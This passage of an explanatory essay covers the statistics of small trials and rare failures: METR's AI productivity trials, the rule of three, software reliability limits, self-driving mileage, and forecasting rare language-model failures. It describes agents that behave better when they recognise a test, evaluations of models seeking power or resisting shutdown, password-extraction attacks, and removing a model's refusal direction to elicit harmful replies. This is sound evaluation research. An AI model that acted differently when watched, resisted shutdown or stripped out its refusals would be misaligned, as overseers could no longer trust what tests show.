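| Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks | The trial loses tasks on which AI would save the most time | Understates the speed-up |
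| Some developers did not finish tasks they had to do without AI; one finished none of them | Long tasks probably drop out of the no-AI group, which then looks faster | Probably understates the speed-up |
| Some developers ran AI agents while doing unrelated work | Nobody knows how many hours belong to which task | Unclear |
| Code quality, documentation and tests differed between the two conditions | The trial compares times for different products | Unclear |
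| Developers chose tasks that suit AI | Time saved on such tasks may exceed the value gained | Overstates the gain in value |

METR considered refusals to take part and withheld tasks the most serious problems. One developer admitted not submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, so the trial missed time savings of 90%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more developers who disliked working without AI. It concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speed-up, and only very weak evidence of how large the speed-up was.

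The change from +19% to −18% among the original developers is about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the second trial was not a strict replication, because it tested different AI tools and only 10 of the 16 original developers returned. Even with perfect cooperation, METR could not have repeated its 2025 trial in 2026, because developers had changed how they work.

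### New designs since February 2026

METR listed six options. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more developers comply, or it could give everyone the same task. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part, and statistical power would fall. The remaining options were observational data, questionnaires, and tests of what AI agents can do alone.

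METR has since tried several of these. The cheapest, published in the same month, used records of real work. METR (2026) had a language model estimate, from 5,305 transcripts of seven of its own technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold across the seven people. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, partly because people give an AI agent the tasks it does quickly, a problem that also arose in the second trial.

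In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate of their speed-up was threefold. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. A programmer can build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week and still gain little if nobody needs it. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how far developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial.

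Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used output data from Anthropic, which had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the code was no worse or more verbose than before, all of Kwa's economic models implied that AI had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree, and there is no control group to settle the question.

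*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. It compares adopters with companies that had not yet adopted the tools to estimate what the adopters would have done without them. This method does not require anyone to give up AI, but it fails if companies adopt the tools when they are already about to speed up. The study found that coding productivity rose, but software output rose by less. For AI agents, Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to slower code review.

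The newest design drops the condition that developers refused, working without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, all participants tried to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and allowed eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

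Participants in the pilot did not have to work without AI and could not withhold tasks. Counting only active human time deals with the hours when an agent works alone. However, this design narrows what the pilot can estimate. It compares one AI model with another, so it cannot measure the gain over working without AI, and a single task gives little information about others. Adding participants would not remove either limit.

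### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology avoided most of METR's problems but had too little statistical power. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants worked on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

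The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would do so. At those rates, about 75 people per group give 90% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level. But only 5 people in the internet group (6.6%) and 4 in the AI group (5.2%) completed the sequence. The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

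The problem was the low baseline rate. To detect a doubling of a 6.6% success rate with the same power, the trial would have needed about 350 people per group. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. This calculation is still informative after the trial because it uses hypothetical effects, not the observed one.

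They then added an unplanned analysis, a hierarchical Bayesian model that combined success and failure on all five tasks and allowed for differences between tasks and between participants. It estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (0.74 to 2.62). The data therefore suggest a modest benefit, with a probability of about 85%, but are also consistent with no benefit.

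Pooling narrowed the interval a great deal, partly because the model assumes that AI's effects on the tasks resemble one another. Few people finished the harder tasks, so the estimate relies on that assumption and on data from the easier tasks. The researchers chose this model from four candidates after seeing the results, though the other three gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

A repeat could use a better estimate of the baseline, but it would not be the same experiment. Two new AI models came out during the trial, and participants received both. The models available in late 2026 are much stronger.

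### Field tests in defence

Armed forces have long had to judge equipment from a few expensive trials. In an operational test, real crews run realistic missions against an opposing force, and weather, terrain and the enemy's choices all affect the measurements. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* summarises an example from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US nonprofit. Testers fly a drone with a radar on six days over one month and measure the distance between a ship's true position and the position the radar reports. The requirement is 250 metres. Sea and air conditions affect every measurement taken on the same day, so each day forms a cluster.

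Some invented numbers show what this does to the conclusion. Suppose testers take 10 measurements a day and the average error is 230 metres. Measurements vary by 50 metres within a day, and daily averages vary by 30. If the testers treat all 60 measurements as independent, the interval runs from about 215 to 245 metres and the radar passes. A mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between days separately, gives a standard error of

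√(30²/6 + 50²/60) = 13.8 metres

and an interval from 203 to 257, so the testers have not shown that the radar meets the requirement. Even this interval is too narrow, because six days give only a rough idea of how much days differ. More measurements on the same six days would hardly help, but more days would.

Testers can also use earlier data, usually from development flights in easier conditions. Suppose those flights gave an average error of 215 metres with a standard error of 6. Weighting the two results by their precision gives 217 metres with an upper limit of 228, so the radar passes comfortably. But that calculation is valid only if the radar performs equally well in both settings. If the testers allow for a typical difference of 20 metres between the settings, the upper limit rises to 248. With an allowance of 25 metres, it is just over 250, and the radar fails. The field test is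 too small to measure that difference precisely, so the verdict depends on the testers' judgement of how realistic the earlier flights were. They should set the allowance before they see the field results.

### Getting more from a single trial

The refund firm faces the same problem on a small scale when it asks 24 of its staff to pose as fraudsters, because it has only one chance to get the exercise right.

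The team running the trial should first write down what counts as a wrong payment, how it will compare the versions, and which result would stop the release. Publishing such a plan in advance is called preregistration. Hong and colleagues preregistered their trial and registered a detailed analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. They still had to replace their planned significance test with one suited to very small counts, and to lower one success threshold after the sessions had ended. Because the plan was on record, readers can see both changes and check that neither depended on the outcome. Preregistration constrains only the researchers, though. METR's second trial would have been just as biased under a perfect plan, because the participants chose what to leave out.

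In a crossover design, each participant tries both conditions in random order. If a person's two results have correlation ρ, a crossover needs (1 − ρ)/2 as many people as a trial with separate groups for the same precision. At a correlation of 0.5, 24 staff who attack both versions provide as much precision as 96 who attack one each. The drawback is carry-over, since someone who finds a trick that works on the old version will try it on the new one straight away. Random order balances this only if the carry-over is equally strong in both directions. A crossover would not have worked in the biology trial, because anyone who had learned a technique with AI in the first month would no longer have been a novice in the second.

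The firm can also record several outcomes for each person. Wrong payments may be too rare to count even under attack, but the firm can note whether each fraudster passed the identity check, changed the bank details or got as far as a payment request. Hong and colleagues similarly split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. However, outcomes from the same person overlap. If each participant's five results had a correlation of 0.4 with one another, the 765 results from 153 people would give only about as much information as 294 independent ones. Progress through the early steps also need not lead to success at the end, which is what the trial set out to measure.

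When participants have dropped out or withheld tasks, a sensitivity analysis shows how far the missing data could change the answer. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) applied one to METR's second trial. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable ones observed, raised the estimate to about 20%.

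TFD warns that this can't correct for selection, because nobody observed the missing tasks. Their true savings could be larger than any in the sample, as with the developer who avoided 20-hour jobs. It can be more informative to calculate what the missing tasks would have had to show to change the result. If half the tasks are missing and the observed half show a 6% saving, the true average saving reaches 30% only if the missing half would have shown 54%. Readers can then decide whether 54% is believable.

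Pooling several small, inconclusive results can narrow the interval but does not remove a bias they share. Weighting METR's two late-2025 estimates by their precision gives a 6% saving with an interval from about −17% to +5%, narrower than either of the originals. But the same refusals and withheld tasks affected both groups, so the pooled estimate probably understates the saving. Adding the early-2025 result would be worse, because the average of a 19% slowdown and an 18% speed-up from different generations of tools would not describe either generation.

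## What a test with no failures can show

Suppose the refund firm runs a batch of simulated requests through the new version and finds no wrong payments. The textbook confidence interval is useless here because it has zero width when there are no failures, but a short calculation gives an upper confidence limit on the agent's failure rate.

### The rule of three

If the agent pays the wrong person with probability *p* on each request, and the requests are independent, the chance of *n* requests in a row without a wrong payment is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

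(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read about an operation with no reported complications, and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They recommended it for samples above 30. For a sample of 30, the rule gives an upper limit of 10%, compared with the exact value of 9.5%.

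| Clean trials | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Wrong payments a month at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 59,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% | 200 |

*Monthly figures assume 2 million requests and are rounded.*

Three hundred trials with no failures are consistent with up to 20,000 wrong payments a month. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the firm needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. After a full release, the agent would handle that many requests in about 11 hours.

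If one wrong payment occurs, the firm has to count the chance of seeing either none or one:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, a test that allows one failure takes about 47,400 trials, and one that allows two takes about 63,000. The firm should decide before testing how many failures to allow. If it plans 30,000 trials and extends the test to 47,400 only when it sees one failure, a version whose failure rate is exactly at the limit will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

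Versions that meet the firm's limit often fail this test too. A version that pays the wrong person once in 20,000 requests has half the failure rate the firm allows, but only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. For an 80% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 134,000. A single failure therefore doesn't prove that a version breaks the limit.

### What the bound means

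As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95% confidence here means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which depends on the firm's prior beliefs. With a flat prior, the two bounds are almost identical. The Jeffreys prior, another common way of expressing ignorance, gives a bound of about 1.9/*n*, so the firm would need only about 19,200 clean trials. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) treat such disagreements between priors as a reason to use an informative one.

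The bound is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. After 300 clean trials, the firm has no reason to expect or budget for 20,000 wrong payments a month. Winkler and colleagues warn that using upper bounds out of caution can backfire when people put them into later calculations, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose the firm runs 300 clean trials on each of ten equally common kinds of request. Averaging the ten bounds gives 1%, although the 3,000 trials together support a bound of 0.1%.

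### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before refund agents existed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once.

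They calculated what an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge should believe after *t*₀ hours without failure. The chance of a further *t* hours without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After any clean period, the observer should give even odds that the next period of the same length will also be clean. Even odds on a billion hours without a failure would take a billion hours of clean testing, or about 114,000 years. After 30,000 clean trials, the formula gives the refund agent only a 1.5% chance of handling a month of 2 million requests without a wrong payment.

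Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the common faults turn up first. Each later one takes longer to find, and fixing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

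Some engineers hoped to avoid this much testing by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority's answer. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable.

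The refund firm could make a similar calculation if it added a second model to check each payment. If the agent errs once in 1,000 requests and the checker misses one error in 1,000, multiplying the rates gives one wrong payment in a million. But a well-forged bank letter could fool both models. If that happened once in 10,000 requests, the firm would still have a 74% chance of seeing no joint failure in 3,000 trials.

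The firm's target is less demanding than aviation's, and the firm could test it with 30,000 simulated requests at moderate cost. A more ambitious target would require an impractical number of trials, as it did for the aircraft engineers. To show a 95% chance of a month without a wrong payment, the firm would need about 117 million trials without a failure, nearly five years of its traffic.

### How far a self-driving car must drive

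Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 32,719 deaths in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, a developer needs

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

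without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock covers 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take about 12.5 years. With one death along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles and nearly 20 years.

Harder versions of the question require more miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths. Showing with 80% power that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. More common events are much easier to test. For reported injuries, a failure-free test would need only 3.9 million miles.

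Waymo's cars have since driven nearly that far, covering 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, 50 million of them in the previous three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. At that pace they would have passed 275 million within days. But the record includes a death. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and died after another car struck them. Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human death rate in RAND's calculation counts every death regardless of blame, so the 435-million-mile figure is the fairer comparison.

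Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic, but it reports 95% fewer serious or fatal crashes combined than human drivers. A few hundred million miles are enough for a firm conclusion about the combined category, but not about fatal crashes alone, because they are rarer.

RAND's figure also doesn't account for what a developer knows before road testing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, calculated that the 275 million miles could fall to 69 million with strong earlier evidence, or rise to 476 million with weak evidence and cautious assumptions.

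### When the true rate is higher than the bound

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use, that the system doesn't change, that testers notice every failure, and that the system behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate can be too low.

The refund firm could reach 30,000 trials by running each of its 60 tasks 500 times. A clean result would show that wrong payments are rare on those 60 tasks. But other kinds of request might trigger a wrong payment nearly every time, and repeating the same 60 tasks would never reveal it. For such failures, the firm has effectively run only 60 trials, and the bound is 4.9%. If the four variants in each group always behave alike, it has effectively run 15, and the bound is 18%. The clean results can't show how closely the trials are related,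 because every trial had the same outcome. The firm has to judge that from other data, such as which of the 60 tasks passed and failed together.

Even 30,000 different requests can mislead if they are the wrong mix. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that nobody could reliably use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. Suppose 1% of real requests are attempted fraud and the agent pays out on 5% of those. Its true failure rate is then 5 in 10,000, five times the limit. If only 0.1% of the test requests are attempted fraud, the test contains 30 of them, and the agent has a 21% chance of finishing with no failures. With the true mix, it would face 300 and almost certainly fail at least once.

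The testers also have to recognise wrong payments. If their grader catches a share *s* of failures and they see none, the bound becomes 3/(*sn*). The grader in the earlier example caught 90%, so the firm would need about 33,300 clean trials instead of 30,000. It would also need evidence for the 90%. If the firm plants 20 wrong payments and the grader catches them all, its miss rate could still be as high as 14% by the same zero-failure calculation. Some wrong payments may leave no sign in the transcript. For example, when a fraudster's documents are perfect, the firm learns of the error weeks later from the customer who should have received the money.

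If the system changes during the test, the earlier trials may no longer count. Suppose the firm rewrites the agent's instructions after 25,000 clean trials and then runs 5,000 more. If the rewrite affects how the agent handles payments, only the last 5,000 count, and the bound is 6 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be a long run without failures. Developers of self-driving cars routinely update them between test drives, and Waymo says its operating environment "changed substantially" between two recent analyses. Adding up all its miles assumes that the older ones still reflect how its current cars perform.

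Evaluation awareness is the hardest of these problems to correct. Made-up order numbers or customers who all write in the same style might reveal the test, and an agent that recognises it might check identities more carefully than it would at work. If the agent recognises 90% of the trials and never fails on those, 30,000 trials without a failure count as 3,000, and the upper bound on its failure rate with customers is 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the test gives no upper bound, and more trials of the same kind don't help. The firm usually doesn't know what share the agent recognises.

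The effects of these errors multiply. If the grader catches 90% of failures and the agent recognises half the trials as tests, 30,000 trials with no recorded failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 2.2 in 10,000, before allowing for related tasks.

### Why hard test cases do not give a rate

The firm's experts will also write the most difficult requests they can think of, with forged letters and hijacked accounts. Suppose 6 of 300 such requests end in a wrong payment. That 2% failure rate applies to the requests the experts invented, while the rate in use depends on how often real fraudsters send comparable ones, which nobody knows. If 1 request in 1,000 is comparable, these attacks will cause about 40 wrong payments a month, well within the firm's limit of 200. If 1 request in 50 is, they will cause about 800.

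A clean result is just as hard to interpret. An agent's having no failures in 300 hard cases doesn't show that it fails on far fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. A beam that holds twice the normal load will hold the normal load, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that software lacks this continuity. Its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not from too much of some measurable stress, so they regard stress testing as at best a help in finding faults. The refund agent might reject every forged letter and still pay the wrong person when two customers share a name, a case no expert would have thought of as hard.

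Hard cases can help estimate the overall failure rate if the firm draws them at random from a known share of its real traffic. Suppose 0.5% of requests involve a change of bank details, and the new version handles 300 randomly chosen ones without a wrong payment. The failure rate on such requests is then at most about 1%, so they add at most about 1 in 20,000 to the overall rate. To stay within its limit, the firm would still have to show that all other requests add no more than another 1 in 20,000. That would take roughly 60,000 trials without a failure, unless the firm could also learn from trials that nearly failed.

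## Estimating rare failures from near failures

A test that records only passes and failures doesn't measure how likely the system was to fail on each request. The refund agent might have one chance in a billion of paying the wrong person on one request and one chance in 1,000 on another, and it would almost certainly pass both. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, use such differences to forecast failures that a test set is too small to contain.

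Evaluators start from a query's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces a specified unwanted behaviour. In any collection of queries, a few have much higher elicitation probabilities than the rest, and the highest will be higher in a larger collection. If the highest probability rises at a steady pace as the collection grows, evaluators can measure that pace on a small test set and estimate the highest probability among the far more numerous queries that the system receives in use.

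### Fitting and extending the line

The evaluators draw test queries at random from the kind they expect in use, estimate each one's elicitation probability *p*, and turn it into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log *p*).

The score rises with *p* and has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores never gives a probability above 1. A probability of 0.0006 has a score of −2, 0.07 has a score of −1, 0.37 has a score of 0 and 0.69 has a score of +1.

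They then take the ten highest scores. For each one they note the share of test queries that score at least as high, which is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest of 1,000 and 2 in 1,000 for the next. They fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares:

log(share of queries above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

The slope *a* is negative, because higher scores are rarer. The worst of *n* queries should be about as bad as a one-in-*n* query, so they set the share to 1/*n* and solve for the score:

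ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*.

(The paper prints this with a minus sign before *b*, which is a slip.)

Suppose the refund firm scores 1,000 requests, the worst request scores −2, and requests become ten times rarer with each extra point. Then *a* is −2.30 and *b* is −11.5. A million requests is a thousand times as many, so the worst of them would score three points higher, at +1. The agent has at most a 0.06% chance of failing on any tested request, but among a million requests it would meet one on which it fails 69% of the time.

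The firm also wants to know the total number of wrong payments. Averaging *p* along the whole line gives a failure rate of

e^*b* × Γ(1 − *a*),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Here the rate is about 2.7 in 100,000, or 54 wrong payments a month. The answer depends heavily on the slope:

| Each extra point makes requests rarer by | Score of the worst in a million | Chance of failing on it | Wrong payments a month |
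|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | +4.3 | 99% | 230 |
| 5 times | +2.3 | 90% | 115 |
| 10 times | +1.0 | 69% | 54 |
| 20 times | +0.3 | 48% | 30 |
| 50 times | −0.2 | 28% | 17 |

*Assuming a perfectly straight line, a worst score of −2 among 1,000 requests, and 2 million requests a month.*

Even if the true line is straight, a slope fitted to ten scores has a standard error of a third or more of its value, so an apparent factor of 10 could easily be 5 or 20. The worst score also varies by about half a point from one set of 1,000 requests to the next. The forecast is still far more informative than the rule of three, which after 1,000 clean trials would allow up to 6,000 wrong payments a month. The extra precision comes from assuming that the line stays straight beyond the scored requests. About 99% of the 54 wrong payments in the forecast come from requests riskier than any of the 1,000 that the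 firm scored.

### Why a straight line

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, gives a reason to expect a straight line. If we repeatedly take the highest of many independent draws, these highest values settle into one of only three patterns for a very wide range of starting distributions. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high level shrinks by the same factor with each further step up, so its logarithm falls in a straight line.

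The theory doesn't show that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel pattern, so support for it has to come from experiments. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern by analogy with training. As developers train a language model with more computation, the logarithm of its average loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation used, and the loss is itself the negative logarithm of a probability. They guess that the same relationship holds for elicitation scores because searching more queries for the worst one resembles training for longer.

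### Probabilities too small to sample

If a query has a 0.0006 probability of producing a failure, it would take about 160,000 replies to see 100 failures, and most queries have far lower probabilities. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, so multiplying the probabilities of those that make up a sentence gives the exact probability of that sentence. They wrote one harmful sentence for each behaviour and calculated its probability as a reply to each query, which takes a single pass through the model.

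This misses every other way of giving the same harmful answer. They also tried the probability of the key word alone, given the words before it. This probability is larger, but it measures a real risk only if an attacker can write the start of the model's reply.

The refund firm could calculate the probability that the agent issues the exact command that pays the wrong account, given the conversation up to that point. It would need access to the model's word probabilities, which not every provider offers. It would also have to account for randomness in the agent's earlier steps, since a different conversation might have led to a different choice.

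### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and the base versions of both.

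They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The 100,000 "queries" in this test were different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

They compared the line with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and uses that curve to estimate the extremes. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

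| What they forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances: share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous substances: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts that make one likely | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50. But 72% of those forecasts came within a factor of ten, so the others must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. More test queries cut the error, from about 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The line also tended to err in the safer direction. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, which relies on typical queries and so tends to underestimate the extremes.

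In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or more full replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any reply that contained a key word for the substance. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.47 when assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst. This check is more realistic because it counts any wording of the answer, but it is also easier because the probabilities were large enough to measure by sampling.

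None of these experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 requests to 2 million means extrapolating by 3.3. The queries for each behaviour also came from the same source as the test set, whereas a firm can't guarantee that its evaluation queries will match its customers' requests.

### When the test set lacks a rare kind of query

Suppose that 1 refund request in 5,000 comes from a fraudster who has taken over a customer's account, and that the agent pays half of these requests. They would cause 200 wrong payments a month, as many as the firm allows in total. A test set of 1,000 requests has an 82% chance of containing none of them. In that case, the line would describe only the other requests and forecast 54 wrong payments a month instead of the true 254. Nobody could detect this mistake from the 1,000 scores or correct it by fitting the line differently.

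Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse this and the other sources of forecast error. Some of the error comes from chance in which queries enter the test set, and this chance usually makes the forecast too high. The fit treats the worst of 1,000 queries as a one-in-1,001 query. Its true rarity, averaged on the logarithmic scale that the line uses, is about one in 1,800, because the worst query is occasionally far rarer than assumed. The tenth-worst is much closer to its assumed rarity, so the fitted scores climb too quickly as queries get rarer. Other ways of assigning the shares can remove this average bias but not the scatter.

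The forecast is also wrong if the true relationship is curved. It is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as queries get rarer, and too low if they rise faster. Scores that follow a bell curve, for example, approach a straight line only as test sets grow very large. Leaving a kind of query out of the test set lowers the forecast, and the error can be arbitrarily large.

The bias towards over-prediction matches what Jones and colleagues found, but it didn't hold for real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was about 60 times too low.

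The difference may come from the queries. One model, following a single set of instructions, wrote nearly all the queries about each dangerous substance, so they were probably much alike, whereas real prompts come from many people with different aims. The refund firm's customers are more like those people, so the firm shouldn't count on the forecast being too high.

### Training a model to fail predictably

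Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model, which means training the finished model a little further, instead of changing the forecast. At each step, they randomly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large set that represents real use. They fit the line to the small set, measure how far it is from the highest scores in the large set, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

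Training a model to be more predictable can make it behave worse. In one run without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The researchers therefore added a safeguard that lets each query influence training only in the direction that lowers its score.

Their main experiment was a game in which a small language model had to keep a password from users who tried to extract it. About 1 attempt in 300 used a much stronger, automatically generated attack. A test set of 44 attempts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold for passwords the model had not trained on. Ordinary safety training, which only tries to lower the scores, and a statistical correction to the forecasts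 each cut it less than sixfold.

The advantage was smaller elsewhere. For a simulated agent that had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, the new training cut the error 14-fold, about as much as training the agent to do better. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible cut the error 3.2-fold and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets.

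The refund firm could try this with account takeovers, because it can write examples of them, but not with a fraud that nobody has thought of, since the training set has to contain the rare kind of query. The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. Fine-tuning would also produce a new version of the agent, so the firm would have to repeat its earlier tests.

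### Importance sampling

The line is only as good as the elicitation probabilities behind it, and the probability of one exact sentence leaves out most ways of failing. Importance sampling can estimate the probability of any failure that a grader recognises. Evaluators sample replies from a version of the model that they have made likelier to fail, then reweight the results to recover the original model's failure rate. Each failing reply counts by the ratio

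weight = (probability of this reply from the original model) / (probability of this reply from the altered model).

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of replies, including those that didn't fail.

Suppose the refund agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying the wrong person on one particular request, and an altered version does so half the time. If the original agent is 5,000 times less likely to give each wrong reply, each one gets a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. Of 500 replies from the altered version, about 250 would be wrong, so the estimated failure rate for the original agent is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original agent 500 times would find no failure 95% of the time.

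In practice the weights are unequal, and if just one of those 250 replies had a weight of 0.02, the estimate would rise by 40%. The method therefore works best when the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. If the original has a kind of failure that the altered model almost never produces, a modest sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to five small open models. They first showed that checking a single answer per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

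To build the altered model, the researchers compared the original's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found the direction associated with refusing, and partly removed it. They kept the altered model close to the original by blending the two models' word probabilities and using the original to finish each reply. They chose the settings through a search on a tenth of the requests.

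The researchers matched the estimates from 10,000 direct samples per request using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts, and the reduction in samples was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

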